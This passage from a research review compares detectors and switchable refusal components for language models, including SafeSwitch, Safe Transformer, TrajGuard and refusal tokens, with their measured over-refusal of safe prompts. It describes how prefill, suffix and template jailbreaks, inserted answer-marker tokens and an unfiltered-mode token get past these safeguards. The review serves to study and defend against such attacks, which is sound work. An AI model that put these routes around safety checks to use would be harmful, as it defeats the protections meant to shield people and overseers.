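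Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its clearest advantage was on persuasive rewrites, which Llama Guard 3 almost always labelled safe. Its worst loss was on template attacks against Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Latent Guard caught every successful template attack on the two Llama models, so a good result on one chat model doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

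The comparison also favored Latent Guard somewhat, because some of its examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. The test prompts included the harmless XSTest questions that a model had refused, and Latent Guard's pool of harmless examples included XSTest questions that the model had answered. Sorry-Bench supplied both harmful examples and harmful test requests. Zhao and colleagues report that widening the pool of harmful examples improved the results.

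Two tests on unfamiliar data went much worse. One used ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to chatbots. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. With Qwen2 or Llama 3 as the chat model, Latent Guard caught only about a third of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 16.5% to 19.9% of the safe ones. With Llama 2, it caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe ones.

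On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard with Qwen2 or Llama 3 detected 20% to 53% of the unsafe text, depending on the category, compared with 50% to 94% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a few examples from the same dataset (such as 50 for sexual content) raised Latent Guard's detection rate to 83% to 96%. These results cover only unsafe text, so they don't show whether the added examples caused more false alarms.

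This dependence on examples fits the earlier finding that harm directions differ between risk categories. A detector built from 200 requests learns the kinds of harm in those requests, and an operator would have to keep adding examples of other kinds. But the signal barely changes when someone fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, are more optimistic about a general signal. They train a linear classifier on the one layer where safe and unsafe text are easiest to separate. They tested it in areas from law and finance to cybersecurity, and in 16 languages other than English, and report that it was significantly more robust than conventional guardrails. However, separating safe from unsafe text within each area is easier than applying one fixed set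 of examples everywhere.

### Reading a signal and writing it back

A direction that a detector uses to read harm can also be added to the activations to try to make the model refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compares these two uses under a prefill attack that starts the answer with "Sure, here is". In the main test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 100% to 3%.

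A probe at the last token of the prompt still detected harmfulness under attack. Harmful prompts that the model answered scored an average of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless instructions. Used as a monitor, the probe flagged all the attacked harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

This perfect result is weak evidence that the probe can resist attacks. As the paper points out, text that the attacker adds to the answer comes after the prompt, so it cannot change the prompt's activations. Catching the attack therefore only requires distinguishing plain harmful requests from everyday instructions, which is easy.

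The same probe did worse on XSTest, where it flagged 12% of the safe prompts and gave the unsafe ones an average score of 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5. Training it on a second collection of harmful requests raised that average to 0.89, but the probe then flagged 64% of the safe prompts.

Writing the signal back was far less selective. None of the layers and strengths tested restored refusals of harmful prompts without also causing many refusals of harmless ones. One of the two best settings restored refusal on 83% of harmful prompts but made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. For the other, the figures were 71% and 50%. The paper does not give the number of prompts behind these figures, so small differences between settings may not mean much.

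A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones because it reads their activations without changing them. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt's activations, so it also moves harmless prompts toward the region where the model refuses. The effect also depends on which tokens are steered. In the study, adding the harm direction only to the answer tokens made the model refuse 48% of 100 harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it to the prompt tokens as well raised these figures to 58% and 40%, probably because the harmless prompts now registered as harmful.

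The study got better results with a vector for the difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying early in an answer. It measured this difference on 260 harmful prompts. When it added the vector to the first half of the answers to 100 other harmful prompts, the model refused 74% of them. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. A similar test on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini restored 69% of refusals.

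These results give some support to separate components for detection and refusal, since the best vector for detection was different from the best vector for steering, and the two were at different positions. They also suggest steering the model only on prompts that the monitor flags. The share of harmless prompts that the system newly refuses could then never exceed the monitor's false alarm rate. But the monitor would have to work against attacks that change the prompt, and the prefill experiment cannot test that.

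### Harm that disappears by the last token

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes against such attacks. The probes follow SafeSwitch's design and read only the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed harmful requests from Sorry-Bench inside jailbreak templates to make 900 jailbreak prompts for each of three models.

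| Probe result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The plain and jailbroken prompts contained the same requests, so the templates caused the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag even more of the safe prompts.

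Larger probes did not solve the problem. The original probes compress each activation to 64 numbers, which might discard useful information, so Doda tried 1,024. Detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. The activations for missed jailbreaks differed from those for harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% of that difference, measured by squared length, lay in directions the original probes could read. The probes had learned how plain harmful requests differ from harmless ones, but the jailbreak templates moved the activations in other directions.

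Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. Doda found the exact text of the original request in 35% to 55% of these prompts, depending on the model. In all the prompts where the text was found, the probe gave a high score somewhere in the request and a low score at the end. In Llama, for example, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.174.

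A detector that used the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak prompt, but also every safe prompt in XSTest. In Llama, the highest score in a safe prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests inside the missed jailbreaks.

This failure also weakens the evidence that the probe detected harm at the earlier tokens. If the probe scores almost 1 somewhere in "How do I kill a Python process?", a similar score within a harmful request doesn't show much. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions may not measure harm at all. Doda acknowledges that high scores at earlier tokens are unreliable on their own.

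Other experiments still make the explanation plausible. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful roleplay prompt with a harmless one in the same form, and found that the difference between them shrank between the request and the start of the answer. Latent Guard reads activations at the end of the user's message, slightly earlier than Doda's probes, but an attacker can write the text before that token too.

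### Following the signal through the prompt

Doda's proposed remedy examines how the activations change from token to token. It has four steps:

1. Compress the activation at each token to 64 numbers.
2. Fit one statistical model to the sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts.
3. Calculate how probable the sequence for a new prompt is under each model.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the first model fits sufficiently better than the second.

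The two models are hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. Doda used two states in each. For a prompt with compressed activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda fitted the models and set the threshold on prompts without jailbreaks.

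| Model | Jailbreak prompts caught | Final-token misses recovered | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3 7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

This is a large improvement on both measures, and no change of threshold in the original probes could have produced it. But the test lacks an important control. All the harmful requests in the jailbreak set were inside long templates, while the safe XSTest prompts were short, ordinary questions, so a detector that reacted to unusual text would also do well. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would show whether the sequence indicates harm or only the presence of a template. Doda calls the method a diagnostic and leaves length-matched jailbreaks and attacks designed to evade it to later work.

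*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses "trajectory" in another sense, to mean the path of one activation through the layers. Its detector compares a prompt with a reference set of harmless ones and tracks how the ranking of its nearest neighbours changes from the first layer to the last. This may reveal a prompt that resembles harmless text in early layers and something else later. But the detector follows only the last token, so it could miss evidence found only at earlier tokens.

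### Watching the answer

A detector can also keep reading activations after the model starts to answer. This should help most with rewritten and obfuscated requests, because Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often returns once the model is writing harmful text.

According to *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ShieldHead (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety head to the model's output layer to score the candidates for each next token and remove the riskiest ones. This head only rates the safety of tokens, so it is not a refusal head. Liu and colleagues object that it needs additional training and judges each step separately, although harm often builds up over a longer passage.

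Judging single tokens also creates many chances for error. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a harmless answer of 200 tokens would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm might affect only one word choice in ShieldHead, but it would be a serious problem for a detector that stops the whole answer.

TrajGuard, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, therefore waits for a sustained change. They fit a benign region and a malicious region in the activations from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each token of an answer, they measure

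$$r_t = d_{\text{benign}}(h_t) - d_{\text{malicious}}(h_t)$$

where each $d$ is a distance to the centre of a region, adjusted for how widely that region spreads. A positive value means that the activation is closer to the malicious region. TrajGuard smooths this value over eight tokens, averages it over eight layers and combines it with earlier values. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge reads the prompt and the unfinished answer. In the main tests, the judge was the same chat model with a different prompt. If it finds the text safe, the score resets and the answer continues.

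Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks with 100 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates, with Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, for comparison.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard did better than Qwen3Guard on three of the four models, but Qwen3Guard checked only the prompts, so this comparison does not show how well a guard model would do if it also read the answers. Attacks that hide a request in a cipher remained difficult to stop. Their average success rate fell from 29% to 14%, and only a judge trained specially on such attacks lowered it further, to about 7%.

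TrajGuard usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories. That is early enough to keep the model from giving most long instructions, but perhaps not a short dangerous answer.

Liu and colleagues report that TrajGuard's false alarm rate stayed below 1.5%, but their results for Vicuna show that this figure is the increase in false positives on XSTest. Without any defence, 37% of safe prompts there already counted as false positives. TrajGuard added no false positives on ordinary instructions.

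Most of this accuracy came from the judge. Without it, false positives rose by 18.4 percentage points. The activations triggered the judge an average of 0.47 times per safe XSTest prompt, so they often failed to separate alarming wording from harm. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without reading any activations, added only one percentage point of false positives, the same as the full system in that test, but took about four times as long. The activations are therefore useful for deciding when to call the judge. Liu and colleagues did not report attack success for the judge alone, so its share of the protection is unknown. A refusal component that acted directly on the trajectory signal would have no judge to correct its false alarms.

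## Separate refusal heads, safety bits and refusal tokens

In TrajGuard, an alarm from the harm detector triggered a second reading by the same chat model. An alarm could also activate weights trained to refuse, as in SafeSwitch, which uses a second output head. Safe Transformer builds a switch into the middle of the network, and refusal tokens put one in the text of the answer.

### How SafeSwitch chooses a head

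SafeSwitch leaves the chat model's own weights alone and adds two small probes and a second output head. As Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSwitch*, the latest version of their paper, a harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it. One probe estimates the probability of the first and the other the probability of the second. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

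$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

If the product is above 0.5, the refusal head $R$ replaces the original output head $W$:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \begin{cases} \text{softmax}(R\,h_L) & \text{if } p_{\text{unsafe}} > 0.5 \\ \text{softmax}(W h_L) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first version of the paper, Han and colleagues added the refusal weights to the original head, which gives $(W + R)h_L$. The head can do the same things as if they had replaced $W$, because any replacement equals $W$ plus some matrix.

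Some made-up probabilities show how the gate behaves:

| Request | Harmful request | Compliance | Product | Head used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary instructions, asked for plainly | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | Ordinary |
| The same request inside a jailbreak | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Refusal |
| How a lock works | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 | Ordinary |
| A borderline request | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Ordinary |

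In the first row, the ordinary head stays on even though the request is almost certainly harmful, because the model will probably refuse without help. But if the compliance estimate is accurate, the model still answers three in ten such requests. The last row also gets the ordinary head, although the estimated probabilities of harm and compliance are both above 50%. An operator can lower the threshold to catch these cases, but this causes more false alarms.

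Each probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The harm probe reads the last token of the prompt, while the compliance probe runs after the model has generated three tokens. Those tokens help show whether the model is complying, but they made the harm probe less accurate. Together, the two probes reached an F1 score of just over 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and at least 87% on three other models. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Reading more of the answer wouldn't help much, since the curves Han and colleagues fitted to their results level off between 87% and 91%.

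The probes were trained on SORRY-Bench, which contains harmful requests in 45 categories and versions of them rewritten with 20 jailbreak techniques. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a harmless one with the same sentence structure. For example, a question about household cleaners for poisoning a neighbour's dog became one about desserts for a friend's party. This makes it harder for a probe to rely on style, but a harmless question about poison would have been a better test of whether it detects harm.

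To train the refusal head, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals with explanations for harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, another safety benchmark. They then trained only the output head on these refusals, with the rest of the model frozen. The head's training data contained no ordinary answers, so the gate has to prevent the head from being used on harmless requests.

### What the head and the gate each contribute

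Han and colleagues also tested each model with the refusal head always on, which separates the head's effect from the gate's. Each cell below gives results for the original model, the model with the head always on, and the model with the gate, in that order. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over GPT-4's on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
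|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% / 2.3% / 6.6% | 73.5% / 36.5% / 62.5% | 32.6% / 17.2% / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% / 2.8% / 11.1% | 70.5% / 40.5% / 61.5% | 37.9% / 20.1% / 34.9% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 71.8% / 2.0% / 9.0% | 74.0% / 30.0% / 54.0% | 28.6% / 16.1% / 27.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9% / 0.8% / 7.6% | 79.0% / 2.0% / 55.5% | 37.7% / 3.6% / 32.2% |

The head provides all of the added safety. With it always on, the models answered an average of 2% of the harmful requests, down from 71%. With the gate, they answered about 9%, because the gate left the head off for some harmful requests.

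In return, the gate restored much of the usefulness lost with the head always on. On average, the models answered 74% of safe XSTest prompts without the head, 27% with it always on, and 58% with the gate. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the always-on head lowered Ministral's score by 33 percentage points, while the gated head lowered no model's score by more than 0.05.

This weakens the third premise of the case for separation, because giving refusal its own weights does not by itself protect ordinary tasks. Ministral answered only 2% of safe prompts with those weights switched on. Leaving them off is what protects ordinary tasks, so the protection depends on how accurately the gate switches them on and off.

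The system may not need a trained head at all, since the same gate could print a fixed sentence such as "I can't help with that." The permanent head refused at least 97% of SORRY-Bench requests, so a fixed sentence would probably give about the same protection. Han and colleagues did not compare the two.

A trained head probably has two advantages over a fixed refusal sentence. First, it can explain the refusal. The share of refusals that included a rationale and constructive suggestions rose from 33% to 70% in Llama and from 33% to 80% in Yi. Second, it can still answer some harmless requests after a false alarm. Llama answered more than a third of the safe prompts even with the head always on.

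False alarms remain the main problem. The gate wrongly predicted an unsafe answer for 21.4% of the XSTest prompts, 9.7% of the AlpacaEval instructions and 1.1% of the TriviaQA questions. The false alarms included "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and a question about bombing the enemy base in a video game. If one request in 100 were harmful and the AlpacaEval rate applied to the rest, 10,000 requests would produce about 960 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

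The XSTest scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers. They are consistent with a set of 200 safe prompts, not the usual 250, and the first version of the paper reported the same scores for an over-refusal test from TrustLLM.

### Unfamiliar requests

Han and colleagues report that harmful outputs fell by about 80% overall. The average reduction was 88% on SORRY-Bench, which supplied training data for both the probes and the head, and 68% on TrustLLM, which supplied training data only for the head. SORRY-Bench also defines harm broadly. It includes a request for a sign promoting the Shinto religion, so some of the prevented answers that counted as harmful were fairly innocent.

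Han and colleagues tested SafeSwitch on unfamiliar requests by training new heads on refusals from only one benchmark. The table shows the share of TrustLLM's harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Head trained on SORRY-Bench | Head trained on TrustLLM | Head trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.1% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.0% |
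| Yi-1.5 9B | 36.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 9.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1% | 20.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% |

The heads trained on SORRY-Bench provide the better test of generalisation, because neither they nor the probes were trained on TrustLLM. With these heads, SafeSwitch roughly halved harmful answers in Llama and Ministral but barely reduced them in Qwen and Yi. Han and colleagues conclude that the method generalises well, which overstates the results for Qwen and Yi.

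The other results for Qwen and Yi are strange because a head trained on TrustLLM did no better on TrustLLM than one trained on different requests. A weak gate can't easily explain this, since the head trained on both benchmarks worked well and presumably used the same gate. Han and colleagues do not discuss the problem, so I would not treat these two rows as strong evidence either way.

SafeSwitch did better on four benchmarks not used in its training, though Han and colleagues tested only Llama on them. Harmful answers fell from 12% to 1.3% on HEx-PHI, from 12.8% to 4.2% on Aya, from 4% to zero on Malicious Instruct and from 6% to 1% on HarmBench. These rates were already low, and a prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests did slightly better on HarmBench, at 0.5%.

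None of these tests holds back a whole jailbreak technique, so they give little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Doda's experiments are more relevant because they tested probes of the same design on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The probes missed 13% to 36% of those requests. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao also doubt this kind of gate, arguing that the activations passed between layers mix too much information to support reliable decisions. They propose reading the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead.

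The closest comparison with training in shared weights involves Circuit Breaker, a method that alters the model's activations on harmful text. Han and colleagues trained it on the same data as SafeSwitch. With Circuit Breaker, Llama answered 25% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 6.6% with SafeSwitch. Their AlpacaEval win rates were similar (31.1% and 30.6%). This favours SafeSwitch, but Han and colleagues did not run the more direct test of whether separate weights help, which is to fine-tune an ordinary model on the refusal head's examples together with harmless requests.

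### How large the refusal head is

Han and colleagues state that SafeSwitch tunes less than 6% of the model's parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output head has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 vocabulary entries, which makes

$$128{,}256 \times 4{,}096 \approx 525 \text{ million}$$

weights. That is about 6.5% of the model's 8.03 billion parameters, slightly more than the paper claims. Yi-1.5 9B has a vocabulary half that size, so its head accounts for only about 3%.

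The share is much larger in small models, because the vocabulary doesn't shrink with the rest of the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, a head of this kind would have about 263 million weights, or 21% of the total. In either case, the head requires little extra computation. It uses the same final activations as the original head, so the system can switch heads without processing the prompt again.

### Safe Transformer's safety bit

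Feng and colleagues designed Safe Transformer to bring the switch inside the network, since an attacker can bypass or remove SafeSwitch's external probe. They inserted new layers halfway through Llama 3.2 1B, which work as follows:

1. The lower half of the model processes the prompt as usual.
2. An added attention block reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a linear layer gives each token a safety score $z_0$ and several other scores.
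3. The safety bit $s$ is 1 if the safety score is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The score comes either from the last token or from an average over the prompt.
4. The model draws the remaining bits at random.
5. Another layer converts all the bits back into a vector, which the upper half of the model reads through attention.

A bit of 1 signals the upper half to answer, and 0 signals it to refuse. An operator can also set the bit by hand.

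Training had two stages. In the first, Feng and colleagues froze the original model and trained the new classifier on 18,000 everyday instructions and 18,000 harmful requests, without any responses. In the second, they froze the classifier and trained the connection between the bit and the answer. They paired each of 9,000 general instructions with a helpful answer, marked $s = 1$, and with one of 12 stock refusals, marked $s = 0$. A question about the benefits of data visualisation tools appeared once with an answer and once with "This is something I cannot assist with." Because the prompt was identical, the bit was the model's only indication of which response to give.

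This separates harm recognition from refusal more fully than SafeSwitch does. The classifier learns about harm without seeing a refusal, and the rest of the model learns to refuse from ordinary instructions. The XSTest results show how well each part works:

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Original model fine-tuned on helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% |
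| Safety bit set to "answer" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Safety bit set to "refuse" | 0% | 100% |
| Safety bit set automatically, last token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Safety bit set automatically, average | 32.4% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit to "refuse" stops every answer, and setting it to "answer" gives nearly the same results as the original model, so the over-refusal comes from the classifier. The model answers 95.2% of safe prompts when the bit is set to "answer" but 32.8% when the classifier sets it, which implies that the classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the safe prompts as unsafe.

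The first stage of training probably explains this. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the average safety score was about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, so the classifier separated them easily. But everyday instructions and harmful requests differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harmfulness, and nothing in the first stage was designed to teach the classifier that killing a Python process is harmless. The matched harmless examples that Xue and colleagues used would be an obvious addition.

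### How robust the safety bit is

Feng and colleagues' headline attack success rate of 0 to 0.7% covers two of their three collections of harmful questions. The rate is higher on the third, AdversarialQA. The table gives average rates over four prompt formats, then the rate for one of them, which appends a suffix to each AdversarialQA question.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on helpful answers | Safe Transformer, last token |
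|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 17.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| CatQA | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| AdversarialQA | 27.3% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| AdversarialQA with suffix | 29.6% | 5.8% | 20.4% |

The suffix attack succeeded more than three times as often against Safe Transformer as against the fine-tuned baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest this happened because the questions differ from the classifier's training data and the added tokens shift its safety score. Averaging the score over the prompt barely reduced the success rate, to 18.6%. Moving the classifier inside the network therefore did not prevent it from misclassifying ready-made prompts, even though these were not designed to attack the safety bit.

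The baseline also makes the other results look better than they should. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it only on helpful answers, but trained Safe Transformer on 18,000 harmful requests and 9,000 examples of refusal. A fair baseline would be trained to refuse the same harmful requests using its ordinary weights. Without one, the low attack success rates may reflect the additional safety data and the model's tendency to refuse almost anything alarming.

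Safe Transformer also loses more performance on ordinary tasks than SafeSwitch. Its score fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss in maths partly to the lack of mathematical training data. But the fine-tuned baseline, which also lacked that data, scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so most of the loss probably comes from the new layers or the way they were trained.

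The new layers also probably don't form a true bottleneck. Feng and colleagues write that the additional bits carry the meaning of the prompt, but the model draws those bits at random when it answers. In their test, changing the bits altered the wording of a poem but not the answer to "What is the capital of France?" The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper layers by another route. Information about harm can presumably take the same route, which would explain why the model still refuses 39% of unsafe prompts when the bit is set to "answer".

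### Refusal tokens

Refusal tokens, the markers that Jain and colleagues put in front of every training response, need no new layers. The operator can adjust how readily the model refuses, without retraining it, by setting a threshold for the probability of the refusal marker. If that probability is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at 0.5. The operator can compare thresholds by computing only one token for each test prompt.

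Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset that covers incomplete and unanswerable questions as well as unsafe ones. They also trained some versions on about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the refused requests but should be answered. The table shows the results before any threshold adjustment.

| Training data | Marker tokens | Unsafe requests refused | Contrast requests refused |
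|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Refusals | One for refusing | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | None | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | One for refusing | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | One for each reason to refuse | 99.2% | 11.6% |

The contrast examples reduced over-refusal far more than the markers did. Adding a single refusal marker to the contrast examples lowered unnecessary refusals by another five percentage points, or about 19 of the 379 contrast requests, but the markers made no useful difference without those examples. This agrees with the earlier evidence that much of the reduction in over-refusal comes from matched harmless data.

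In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. After training on 2,000 such refusals, the model also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, which it had almost never done before. Adding 2,000 contrast examples, in this case answerable questions about dated events, prevented this. The markers limited the effect when the training data contained few refusals, but not when it contained many.

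Using a separate marker for each reason for refusal allows finer control. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two of the five categories, refusals in those categories rose by about five and eight percentage points, while refusals of contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Applying the same threshold to a single refusal marker raised unnecessary refusals to 22.8%. But Jain and colleagues chose the category thresholds using the same queries they used to report results, so the gain may be smaller on new queries.

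The marker influences the answer but does not determine it. After a refusal marker, the model refused in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. After an answer marker, it answered in 277 cases and refused in 46, about one in seven. The marker's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, differing from actual refusal rates by an average of 0.27. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by testing rather than read a probability of 0.3 as a 30% chance of refusal.

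Even with refusal tokens, the decision to refuse comes from the same weights and output head as the rest of the model's output. The tokens are a way to adjust refusal. Jain and colleagues assume a user without malicious intent and did not test the tokens as a defence against jailbreaks. They note that an attacker could insert the token that marks an answer at the start of a response. A provider can block this by preventing users from inserting these tokens, but someone who runs the model directly can insert any token.

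*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* extends the idea to three modes, which an operator selects with a token in the system instructions. One mode gives lawful and constructive answers, one refuses, and one answers without a filter so that developers can test for risks. An external moderation system can trigger the refusing mode, so the token acts as a gated refusal component without separate weights. The unfiltered mode adds a risk, since anyone who learned its token and could insert it could use it to jailbreak the model.

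### Requests that deserve a partial answer

All of these switches choose between answering and refusing, but some requests are best met with something in between. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry may be a thief or a worried owner. A useful response could describe the weakness in general terms and explain how to protect a car, without explaining how to build the equipment thieves use. A switch based only on a "harmful" or "harmless" label can't select this kind of partial answer.

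*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which is to judge the safety of the answer instead of the intent behind the request. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to reason about a written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how unsafe they are. An answer can also help indirectly, for example by offering a safe alternative to what the user asked for.

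In a simplified example, suppose the reward were helpfulness minus severity. Full instructions for stealing the car might score $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and a bare refusal might score 0. A general explanation with advice for owners might score $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, so training would favour it. A training set of only refusals and full answers would contain no examples of this third option.

OpenAI reports that this training made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made answers substantially more helpful. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with the earlier o3, and these models differ in much more than their safety training, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments. The method trains the model's ordinary weights, so developers can improve on blunt refusals without adding a separate component.

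The objection applies more to what these components learned than to the use of a switch. Feng and colleagues trained their refusing mode on 12 stock sentences, so it could produce little else. SafeSwitch's head learned to explain its refusals, but it still refuses. A developer could instead train the same head on safe partial answers, so that the gate would switch between ordinary and cautious answers.

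Two existing steering methods aim for safe responses that offer more than a bare refusal. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (2025) uses a different vector for each category of risk to steer the model toward safe, relevant content without forcing a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves which requests the model refuses, but steers the refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

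Partial answers would also complicate the scoring. In many of the 29 cases where Jain and colleagues' model answered after a refusal marker, it gave a disclaimer first. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, it wrote that it had no personal opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus. The automatic judge counted this as a mismatch, although Jain and colleagues consider the response appropriate.

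False alarms would do less harm with a cautious mode, because someone asking how to kill a mosquito would still get useful advice. But even a partial answer could be dangerous for some requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. A gate for such a system would have to estimate how severe the harm could be, which neither SafeSwitch's probes nor Safe Transformer's single bit was trained to do.

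## Keeping safety and task learning in different weights

SafeSwitch protects ordinary tasks mostly by leaving its refusal weights off, so we can learn little from its results about whether a model can learn safety and other tasks without one damaging the other. Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Training on other tasks can also weaken refusal, even when every training example is harmless, and companies routinely fine-tune finished chat models for their own purposes.

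### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%. A model they had trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

Other studies found much smaller losses, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on school maths problems with LoRA raised its rate of harmful responses from 2.4% to 8.8%. *The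 Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 2.9% with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that maths training weakened refusal, though less than training on harmful data did.

Differences in training data may explain part of this gap. Guo and colleagues' examples included general instructions from Alpaca, which probably teach a model to comply with requests more broadly than maths problems do. The researchers also found that LoRA protected less well as training data increased.

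Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the harmless examples that conflicted most with safety training, the ones that conflicted least, and random ones. All three sets weakened refusal to a similar degree. Refusal is therefore unlikely to weaken mainly because some harmless examples push the weights against what safety training taught, although this is a common explanation.

Guo and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning disrupts the route from harm recognition to refusal. They applied the output head to the activations after each layer to see which words were most likely at that stage. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that start a compliant answer gained strength sooner and were stronger by the last layer. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise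 reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but preserved harm detection.

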